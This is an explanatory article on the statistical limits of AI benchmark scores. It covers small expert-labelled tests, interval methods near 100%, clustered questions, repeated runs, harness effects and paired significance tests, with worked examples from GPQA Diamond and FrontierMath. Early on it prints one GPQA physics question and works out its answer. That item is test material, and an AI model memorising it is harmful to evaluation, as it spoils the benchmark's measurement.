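# Statistical limits of AI benchmarks: saturation, small expert-labelled tests and rare failures

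## What is a benchmark score, and why are the hardest tests small?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. These are mostly large language models, systems that take in text and write text in reply. The questions can come from any field where people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests. Every model answers the same questions and receives a single score. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that research and governance both depend on measuring capabilities precisely. The reliability of a score depends partly on the number of questions in the benchmark, and the hardest tests often have very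 few.

Evaluators usually score a model's answers against an answer key, which the question writers supply. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is multiple choice, so its key is a list of letters. About 80% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, require an exact answer instead, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On FrontierMath, Epoch's own collection of very hard mathematics problems, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* specifies one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. In programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified, the model changes a piece of software, and the change passes or fails the test code, which serves as the key.

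Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public library of evaluation code, gives a typical question. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart clearly. The energy of a short-lived state is slightly uncertain. For the shorter-lived of these two, the uncertainty is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴, is larger. The scoring code checks only the letter of the answer, so a correct guess gets the same score as a correct derivation.

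The score is then an average. When Inspect Evals ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 once through 198 GPQA questions in December 2025, the model answered 129 correctly, a score of 65.2%. Every question has the same weight, so the mix of subjects affects the result. Humanity's Last Exam leans towards mathematics, so its overall score depends more on mathematics than on other subjects.

Models also answer with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Evaluators therefore often ask each question several times and average the results for that question before averaging over the test. When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had 48 problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch's own harness (the prompts, tools, limits and scoring code an evaluator uses to run a model). Together, the two runs solved eight different problems. The change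 of harness may partly explain why the runs solved different problems, and chance may explain the rest.

### The imagined supply of questions

People use a model's score on 198 science questions to judge how good it is at graduate-level science in general. This requires an assumption about how the questions relate to the wider subject. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly treats them as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Opinion polls rely on the same reasoning. A pollster talks to a thousand voters to learn about millions, and can estimate how far off the poll is likely to be because the voters were chosen at random. Benchmark questions correspond to the voters in a poll, but there is no list of all possible questions to draw them from.

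*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things a score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set. If a model always gave the same answers, its benchmark accuracy would have no uncertainty, because it would be a simple count. Most of the uncertainty comes from using the fixed set to estimate performance on the wider pool of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, illustrates this with GPQA results. The margins are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models can differ reliably on the 198 questions without differing reliably on the wider pool.

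Hardly anybody draws benchmark questions at random. People write them, collect them from wherever they are available, and throw many away. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *CUAD*, a dataset for testing whether models can find important clauses in contracts, took their contracts from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public filing system. They had a good reason to use these contracts, which contain many clauses that are rare elsewhere. But they note that such contracts are also more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general, so a model's score on them is a doubtful guide to how it would do on an ordinary lease.

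Choosing questions for their difficulty makes a test even less like a random sample. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (one asks in which year the Colombian municipality of Sonsón was founded), contains questions that OpenAI chose partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with them. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) concludes that SimpleQA is deliberately hard and not a representative sample of factual knowledge. Phan and colleagues selected for difficulty more systematically. They tried each candidate question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer, a practice called adversarial filtering. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to expert review.

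A random draw also requires that questions be selected independently of one another, and many tests break this requirement too. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and some multilingual tests put the same question in ten languages. A model that misreads the passage will tend to lose several points at once, so the test provides less independent information than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller calculated this effect for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When he accounted for the grouping, the uncertainty in the score was about three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent.

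The statistics are still useful, but they apply only to the supply of questions a test draws from. For Humanity's Last Exam, that supply is something like all further questions that the same kind of expert would submit, the same models would fail and the same reviewers would approve. An error bar estimates how far a model's score may be from the score it would get on that whole supply. It doesn't measure how well the supply represents what the reader has in mind, such as expertise in chemistry, and adding more questions of the same sort doesn't improve that match. Filtering can also bias comparisons, because a model used to filter the questions starts with a handicap that a later model may not share.

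### Why hard questions are expensive

Easy questions are cheap to produce, and old benchmarks have thousands of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Position* that the big, well-known tests mostly cover fairly simple tasks that many models have already mastered, while tests of advanced or specialised work often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. These tests are small because reliable answers are expensive. Ordinary annotators usually can't answer questions hard enough to challenge the best models, so a specialist has to write each one and another has to check it. Benchmarks made this way are called expert-labelled test sets.

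GPQA shows what the checking involves. David Rein and seven colleagues built it by paying experts to write questions in their own fields. Another expert in the same field then tried to answer each question and commented on it, the writer had a chance to revise, and a second expert tried the revised version. Agreement between the validators and the writer is evidence that a question has one objectively correct answer. Over everything the team collected, the validators agreed with the writer 65% of the time. (This figure often appears next to the smaller Diamond subset, but it belongs to the whole collection before any filtering.)

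Three skilled people from outside the field also attempted each question. They could search the whole web, were offered large bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that their accuracy was 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is why the set's full title includes the term "Google-proof".

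Most people now use "GPQA" to mean GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently runs models on benchmarks, describes them as the most challenging in the collection. A question qualified if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. The subset's answers therefore have more support than those of the full collection, though agreement between experts does not prove that an answer is correct.

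GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, excluding the lead researcher's salary, or about $600 for each of the 198 questions in its Diamond subset. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough budget for one question is two hours of skilled work, with 30 minutes for the writer, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of the three outsiders. Experts were also hard to recruit, because the people who know most about a subject tend to have good jobs already and little need of extra income.

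Labelling contracts costs far more. CUAD consists of 510 contracts in which law students marked every clause belonging to any of 41 categories, about 13,000 clauses in total. Each student had 70 to 100 hours of training and followed more than a hundred pages of rules, and three other annotators verified every label. Hendrycks and colleagues value this work at over $2 million, or roughly $4,000 a contract. They assume 9,283 pages, at least four readings of each, five to ten minutes per reading and a rate of $500 an hour, which gives a range of about $1.5 million to $3.1 million. Because $500 is the hourly rate of a lawyer at a large US firm and students did much of the labelling, the figure is better read as what the labour would cost on the open market than as what anyone paid.

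The scarce resource for FrontierMath is research mathematicians' time. More than 60 mathematicians, including professors and Fields medallists, contributed to the original set (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could verify and that a guesser would have less than a 1% chance of getting right. These answer requirements rule out most of the questions a mathematician would naturally think of, such as requests for a proof. Other mathematicians then reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. For Tier 4, the most difficult part, Epoch AI held a retreat where participants wrote problems and a panel of judges assessed them. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath. Epoch AI says the main cost of a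 sister project, made up of unsolved problems, is paying mathematicians.

Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions in its final set, is much larger than most expert tests. Its organisers ran an open competition with a $500,000 prize pool, and nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions supplied the questions. The prize pool works out to $200 per question in the final set, and contributors were also listed as authors.

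| Test | What it contains | Questions | Worth of one question | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one paper) | Competition mathematics for US school students | 15 | 6.7 points | Bowyer and colleagues |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 43 | 2.3 points | Epoch AI |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 198 | 0.5 points | Inspect Evals |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks from real software projects | 500 | 0.2 points | Bowyer and colleagues |
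| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions in over 100 subjects | 2,500 | 0.04 points | Phan and colleagues |

A reported score can be based on fewer problems than these totals. Epoch has published two of the Tier 4 problems and normally reports scores only on the 41 that remain private. Breaking results down by subject leaves even fewer problems per score. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the original FrontierMath divided about 300 problems into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

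### Standard error, confidence interval and power

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If the same model were tested on many fresh sets of 198 questions, its scores would vary because some sets would happen to suit it better than others. Inspect Evals gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for GPT-5.1's score of 65.2% on GPQA Diamond. Longer tests have smaller standard errors, but halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

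A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For the GPT-5.1 result, the usual 95% interval runs from about 58.5% to 71.9%. The 95% means that if the whole exercise were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true value. It is not the probability that the true value lies in this particular range, though people commonly read it that way. The share of intervals that actually contain the true value is called coverage, and on small tests the standard method's coverage can fall below 95%.

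Statistical power is the probability that a comparison detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. One model might answer 60% of the whole supply of questions correctly and another 65%. If each were tested on its own random draw of 40 questions, a conventional significance test, which checks whether a gap is larger than chance would readily produce, would detect the difference in fewer than one trial in ten. Failing to find a gap is then very weak evidence that the models are equally good. A small lead is also weak evidence that one model is better. When GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record by a single problem, Epoch AI noted that the lead was not statistically significant.

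## How precise is one model's score on a small test?

When every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score depends on two numbers, the share of correct answers p and the number of questions n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-5.1 answered 129 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, so p is about 0.652. Then p(1 − p) is 0.227, dividing by 198 gives 0.00115, and the square root of that is 0.034, the standard error of 3.4 percentage points that Inspect Evals reported. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, because 95% of the area under a normal distribution, or bell curve, lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Individual answers are scored zero or one, so they don't follow a bell curve, but the average of enough answers approximately does. This result is called the central limit theorem, and it doesn't specify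 how many questions are enough.

### Forty out of 41

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, gives a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Forty correct answers on the 41 private problems that Epoch AI normally uses for scoring would be 97.6%, while 42 out of all 43 would round to 97.7%, so Astra probably missed one private problem. This is an inference, because OpenAI gives no count and an average over several runs could produce the same figure. (The same table gives an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.0%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 41 or 43 produces.)

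With one miss in 41, the standard error is 2.4 points and the usual interval runs from 92.8% to 102.3%, even though no score can exceed 100%. Cutting the interval off at 100% would not fix the problem, because the lower end is also too high. The formula estimates the spread from the observed score, and that estimate becomes very small when the score is near 100%. If Astra had solved all 41 problems, the standard error would have been zero and the interval would have run from 100% to 100%, although a model that solves 41 problems could still fail on others.

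*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025; CLT is the central limit theorem) reports both faults in real results from a 15-question AIME mathematics paper and a 20-question test in which models spell out strings of letters using a separate tool for each letter. It also shows that the interval passes 100% when the share of wrong answers is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). This means three mistakes or fewer whether the test has 41, 198 or 10,000 questions, so a longer test doesn't help if the model makes almost no mistakes on it.

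### Three intervals that behave better

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but changes where the spread comes from. For each candidate value of the true accuracy, it uses the standard error that a model with that accuracy would have, and it keeps the candidate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. A model with a true accuracy of 87.4% would have a standard error of 5.2 points on 41 questions, so a score of 97.6% is just within reach. A model with a true accuracy of 99.6% would have a standard error of only about 1 point, and 97.6% is again just within reach. The interval is therefore lopsided, with much more room below the score than above it. Solving for the two endpoints gives the formula, where z is 1.96:

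(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each possible count instead of a bell curve. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a model would get 40 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the accuracy at which it would get 40 or fewer right 2.5% of the time. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but the intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

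The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior (a statement of how plausible each accuracy was before the test) and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior under which every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After 40 right answers and one wrong one, the updated distribution is Beta(41, 2), a standard curve whose two numbers are the counts of right and wrong answers, each plus one. The interval is the middle 95% of that curve. A reader who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies inside the interval, which a confidence interval does not allow. This prior has only the weight of two imaginary answers, which limits the force of critics' objection that the choice of prior is arbitrary. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models whose true accuracies clustered in a narrower range, the main effect was that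 intervals were too wide on small tests, and this problem faded quickly as they added questions.

| Method | 40 of 41 correct | 41 of 41 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 92.8% to 102.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 87.4% to 99.6% | 91.4% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 87.1% to 99.9% | 91.4% to 100% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 87.4% to 99.4% | 91.6% to 99.9% |

The three alternatives nearly agree, and all give Astra a lower end more than five percentage points below the usual formula's. The usual interval implies that the model fails at most about one such problem in 14, but the other three are consistent with a failure rate of one in eight.

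### How often does the usual interval miss?

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true accuracy, which nobody knows for a real model. Bowyer and colleagues therefore simulated the tests. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy across the 80,000 simulated tests. Repeating the simulation with five different random seeds barely changed the results.

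At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and this share was even lower on smaller tests. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the test's results thousands of times to measure how much the average varies, also contained the true accuracy too rarely. The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals stayed close to their stated coverage even on the small tests.

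Part of the shortfall comes from tests on which the model gets every question right or every question wrong, because the usual interval then shrinks to a single point and misses the true accuracy. If every true accuracy is equally likely, then every count of correct answers from 0 to n is equally likely too, so these scores come up in two out of every n + 1 tests. That is half of all tests with 3 questions, 18% with 10 questions and 2% with 100.

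This design gives a lot of weight to extreme accuracies, but the best models now have such accuracies on many tests. Suppose a model's true accuracy on problems like those in Tier 4 is 95%. On 41 such problems, it has a 12% chance of a perfect score, in which case the usual interval is the single point 100% and misses the true accuracy. The exact probabilities of all possible scores imply that the usual interval contains the true accuracy in only 87% of tests, while the Wilson interval contains it in about 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with the true accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, and found much the same pattern.

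Miller, by contrast, recommends the usual formula. He thinks the central limit theorem applies to any test with many questions, and that bootstrapping is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula works on tests with thousands of questions, and Miller makes no claim about tests with 15. They disagree about which method should be the default. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the better intervals are just as easy to compute and no worse on large tests, so nobody should have to decide whether a given n is large enough, and they deliberately avoid naming a threshold.

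The difference between the usual interval and the Wilson interval depends as much on the score's distance from the ceiling as on the number of questions. For GPT-5.1's 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, the Wilson interval runs from 58.3% to 71.4%, within half a point of the usual interval at each end, which is too small a difference to affect a decision. OpenAI reports 96.0% for Astra on the same test, which corresponds to 190 correct answers. For that score, the usual interval runs from 93.2% to 98.7%, and the Wilson interval is about a point lower at each end, from 92.2% to 97.9%.

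When a small test is divided into parts, the choice of statistical method can matter for middling scores too. OpenAI has access to some FrontierMath problems but not others, so Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared the two groups. On Tier 4, which then had 48 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. Epoch AI reports that the difference is not statistically significant. A test based on the bell curve gives about a 3% chance of a gap that large if both groups were equally hard for the model, which is below the conventional 5% limit for significance. Fisher's exact test, which uses the exact probabilities of the counts, gives about 7%. Fisher's test tends to overstate this chance when the counts are small, so the true figure may well lie between the two, but a result that depends on the choice of method is weak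 evidence either way.

Miller's general formula works with partial credit and with averages over repeated runs, because it takes the variance of whatever scores the questions received, divides it by n and takes the square root. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas need counts of right and wrong answers. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong answers even for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

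### Questions that come in groups

All of these single-score intervals assume independent questions. Miller's correction for grouped questions, which roughly tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for pairs of questions from the same group:

(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

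Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score on the whole test, and the sum covers all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. In the extreme case where a model always gets either all or none of a group's questions right, each group provides only as much information as a single question.

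Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three tests. RACE-H is another reading test, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each given in ten languages. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
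|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H and gives a much less precise score.

The clustered correction is also a large-sample method, so it needs many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither the ordinary nor the clustered formula gave the right coverage on small grouped tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy, scattered around the overall accuracy, had the right coverage at all test sizes. This model runs in a fraction of a second but requires a short program instead of a formula.

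### Which questions, and which answers

A score can differ from the true accuracy because of the questions that happened to be on the test, and also because of the answers the model happened to give that day. Miller shows that the two contributions add up:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

In his worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the variance of those chances is 1/12. For a question that the model gets right with probability x, the variance of a single answer is x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 over all the questions. The total variance is therefore 1/4, and two-thirds of it comes from the randomness of the answers.

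Asking each question K times and averaging the answers divides the 1/6 by K and leaves the 1/12 alone. Two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four runs by half and six runs by five-ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. On a test of 198 questions, this gives the following standard errors:

| Runs per question | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points |
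| 4 | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited | 2.1 points |

The remaining 2.1 points come from the choice of questions. Repeated runs on the same 198 questions don't show how the model would do on others, so only adding questions reduces this part. On an expert-labelled test, new questions cost money, while further runs take only computing time.

When a model answers each question several times, the evaluator should average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from those averages, because the answers to one question form a group, just as the questions about one passage do. Ten runs through 198 questions produce 1,980 answers but only 198 averages. In Miller's example, the correct standard error is 2.2 points, and counting every answer as a separate question, with n = 1,980 in the formula, wrongly gives 1.1.

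The share of the variance that comes from random answers differs between models and tests. In Epoch AI's two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the 48-problem version of Tier 4, the model solved four problems in both runs and four in only one. Applying Miller's method to those four inconsistent results gives a within-question share of a little under 40% of the total variance. This estimate is crude, because it rests on four problems and the two runs used different harnesses. If it is about right, unlimited repetition would have reduced the standard error from 4.8 points to 3.8.

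On a very short test, randomness in a model's answers can by itself change the score a lot. If the model's chances of getting each question right were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Miller assumes, the run-to-run standard deviation on a 15-question AIME paper would be 10.5 points, or about a question and a half. Two runs of the same model could then easily differ by 13 points, or two questions. Scores would vary less for a model that gets most questions either always right or always wrong.

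When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, the evaluator can remove the within-question part entirely by using the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score, instead of sampling an answer. Miller recommends this where possible. But the best models usually reason at length before they answer hard questions, and the method doesn't work when they do.

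Some evaluators reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. At zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. Miller advises against doing this just to get a steadier score. On a true-or-false test with the same evenly spread chances, the model would then always be right on questions where its chance of success was above one half, and always wrong where it was below. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one run at the normal setting, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average accuracy rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

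### What no interval includes

These calculations treat the harness as fixed, but a different harness can change a score by far more than the standard error. A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. A larger test would not have reduced this 37-point difference.

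Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides the choices that affect a score into benchmark setup and model access. Setup includes the wording of the prompt and the scoring method. Access includes which company's API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model) the evaluator uses. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch marks two of these choices as having a high impact, the API provider and the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps). Even a standard multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. The Decoder reports that Epoch compared four popular software libraries for running GPQA Diamond and found that their prompts and temperatures differed. EleutherAI's library sets the temperature to 0.0, which Miller warns can shift the average.

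Hardware limits can also decide whether an answer counts as correct. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, models carry out tasks inside a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own share of memory. If the container's guaranteed memory is also its maximum, a momentary spike in memory use can shut it down and fail a model that would otherwise have succeeded. The public leaderboard uses a more lenient system that tolerates such spikes. Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings to measure how much they affect the score. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's harness ends an attempt after a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and allows each piece of the model's code 30 seconds to run, so a score measures what the model can do within those limits.

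Differences in setup may cause small discrepancies between published scores, but chance could also explain many of them. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on the corrected Tier 4, while OpenAI's table gives it 87.8%. On 41 problems, those scores correspond to 37 and 36 correct answers.

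Each figure in OpenAI's table is also the model's highest score at any effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Choosing the highest of several scores favours lucky runs. If four settings were equally good and their results varied independently, the best of the four would on average exceed the model's typical score by about one run-to-run standard deviation. An interval calculated from 40 correct answers out of 41 doesn't account for this selection, because the calculation assumes there was only one run.

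Some evidence suggests that such choices do not greatly distort published GPQA scores. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its standardised runs. Most agreed closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But each GPQA answer is a single letter, so the harness has relatively little effect on the score. Agreement on GPQA is therefore a poor guide to how much the setup matters on tests where the model uses tools or works through many steps, as in ARC-AGI-3.

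## How many questions does it take to tell two models apart?

On FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI reports 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 36 and 40 of Epoch AI's 41 private problems. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 74.5% to 94.7% for Fable 5 and from 87.4% to 99.6% for Astra. These intervals overlap, but that doesn't show that the difference is insignificant, even though checking for overlap is a common way to test such a lead.

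Suppose two models each have a standard error of 3.4 points, like GPT-5.1 on GPQA Diamond. If their errors are independent, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.4² + 3.4²), or 4.8 points. A gap of 9.4 points is then significant at the 5% level. Waiting until the two 95% confidence intervals no longer overlap is a stricter test. Each interval extends 6.7 points either side of the score, so the scores must be 13.3 points apart. This is too strict because independent errors are unlikely to both be that large at once, in opposite directions. It amounts to using a significance level of about 0.6%, which dismisses many real differences.

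### Comparing question by question

Even 9.4 points is too high a threshold when both models answered the same questions. If the test happens to contain unusually hard questions, both scores fall, and the gap between them changes much less than either score does. A paired comparison makes use of this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and working only with the differences. Miller gives the standard error as

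paired standard error = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

where dᵢ is the difference on question i and d̄ is the average difference. An equivalent form uses the two models' separate standard errors and the correlation r between their scores on individual questions:

paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

If r is 0.5 and both standard errors are 3.4 points, the paired standard error is 3.4 points instead of 4.8, so a gap of 6.7 points is significant. Doubling the number of questions without pairing would have the same effect. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because different models tend to do badly on the same questions and the evaluator already has the data.

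Evaluators often don't publish the data these formulas need, though. The first requires every answer and the second requires the correlation, so Miller asks developers to publish pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlations. In 2024 he found that reports of question-and-answer tests mostly omitted error bars, with the Llama 3 report as a notable exception. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, still describes reporting a single accuracy figure per model as the dominant practice. The tables in OpenAI's Astra announcement list scores without standard errors.

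### The exact test

In a paired comparison where answers are scored right or wrong, most questions contribute nothing to the gap between the two models, because both models solve them or both fail them. The gap comes only from the discordant questions, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses this. If two models are equally good, each discordant question is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction. For small counts, the evaluator can calculate it exactly from the binomial distribution. Chandrahas's library does so when there are fewer than 25 discordant questions and otherwise uses an approximation.

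Astra missed one of the 41 problems and Fable 5 missed five. It isn't publicly known whether Fable 5 solved the problem that Astra missed. If both models failed it, Astra solved the same problems as Fable 5 plus four more, a split of 4 to 0. The chance that four coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴, so p = 0.125. If Fable 5 did solve it, the split is 5 to 1 and p = 0.219. In both cases, the ten-point gap is not significant on one run each. The exact test tends to give p-values that are too high with so few questions. A common correction for this halves the 0.125 to 0.063, which is still above the 5% limit.

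A run of five wins and no losses gives p = 0.063, and six gives 0.031. Six wins without a loss is therefore the smallest significant result on any test of this kind, however many questions it has. Each loss raises the number of wins required:

| Losses | Wins needed for p below 0.05 | Gap on 41 questions | Gap on 198 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 14.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 8 | 17.1 points | 3.5 points |
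| 2 | 10 | 19.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 12 | 22.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 15 | 24.4 points | 5.1 points |

Some headline-making leads on Tier 4 fall short of this. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75% in Epoch AI's own runs. On 41 problems, those scores most likely mean 36 and 31 correct answers, a lead of five. Even if Fable 5 solved every problem that GPT-5.5 solved, plus five more, the difference would not quite be significant. The Decoder adds that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and the gap between that score and 88% is large enough to be clear without a statistical test.

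Astra and Fable 5 may still differ in how good they are at research mathematics. Ten points is the best estimate of the gap, but 41 problems with one attempt each are too few to show whether the lead would hold up on other problems.

Some of the disagreement between two models is also due to randomness in their answers. In Epoch AI's two runs of GPT-5 Pro, the results differed on four of 48 problems, or 8%. At that rate, the difference between two single runs of the same model would have a standard error of about 4 points. If the evaluator averages several runs to reduce this noise, the score on each question can be a fraction, so McNemar's test no longer applies. Chandrahas's library includes a permutation test that does. It randomly flips the sign of each question's score difference, repeats this many times, and counts how often the resulting average gap is as large as the real one.

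### The smallest gap a test can reliably find

An evaluator planning a test needs to know in advance what size of difference it could detect. Let D be the share of questions on which the two models disagree. When the gap between them is small, the paired standard error is close to √(D/n). An observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would fall short half the time, so the test would have a power of only 50%. To reach the conventional 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Adding the two numbers gives

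smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(D/n)

| Share of questions on which the models disagree | 198 questions | 500 questions | 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 points | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 8.9 points | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 40% | 12.6 points | 7.9 points | 3.5 points |

The three columns match the sizes of GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam. If two models' results differ on one question in five, GPQA Diamond can reliably detect a gap of about 9 points or more. Smaller gaps can still be statistically significant, as the earlier table shows, but only with some luck.

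Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed: 7.85 × D / (difference)². With the same 20% disagreement, reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740 questions, and a 1-point difference takes nine times as many. At roughly $600 each, which is what GPQA Diamond questions cost, 1,740 questions would cost about $1 million.

Miller's version separates the two sources of disagreement, so it also shows how much repeated runs help. In his example, the test has 198 questions, difficulty is spread evenly, and the models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He also finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if the answers contain no randomness, and advises that new tests should have at least 1,000. Because of an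 arithmetic error, both calculations put the variance of the difference in the models' chances at 1/9, when his assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. Correcting this changes the 198-question figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points, and the 969 questions to about 730. His advice still holds, because the randomness in real answers raises the number of questions needed.

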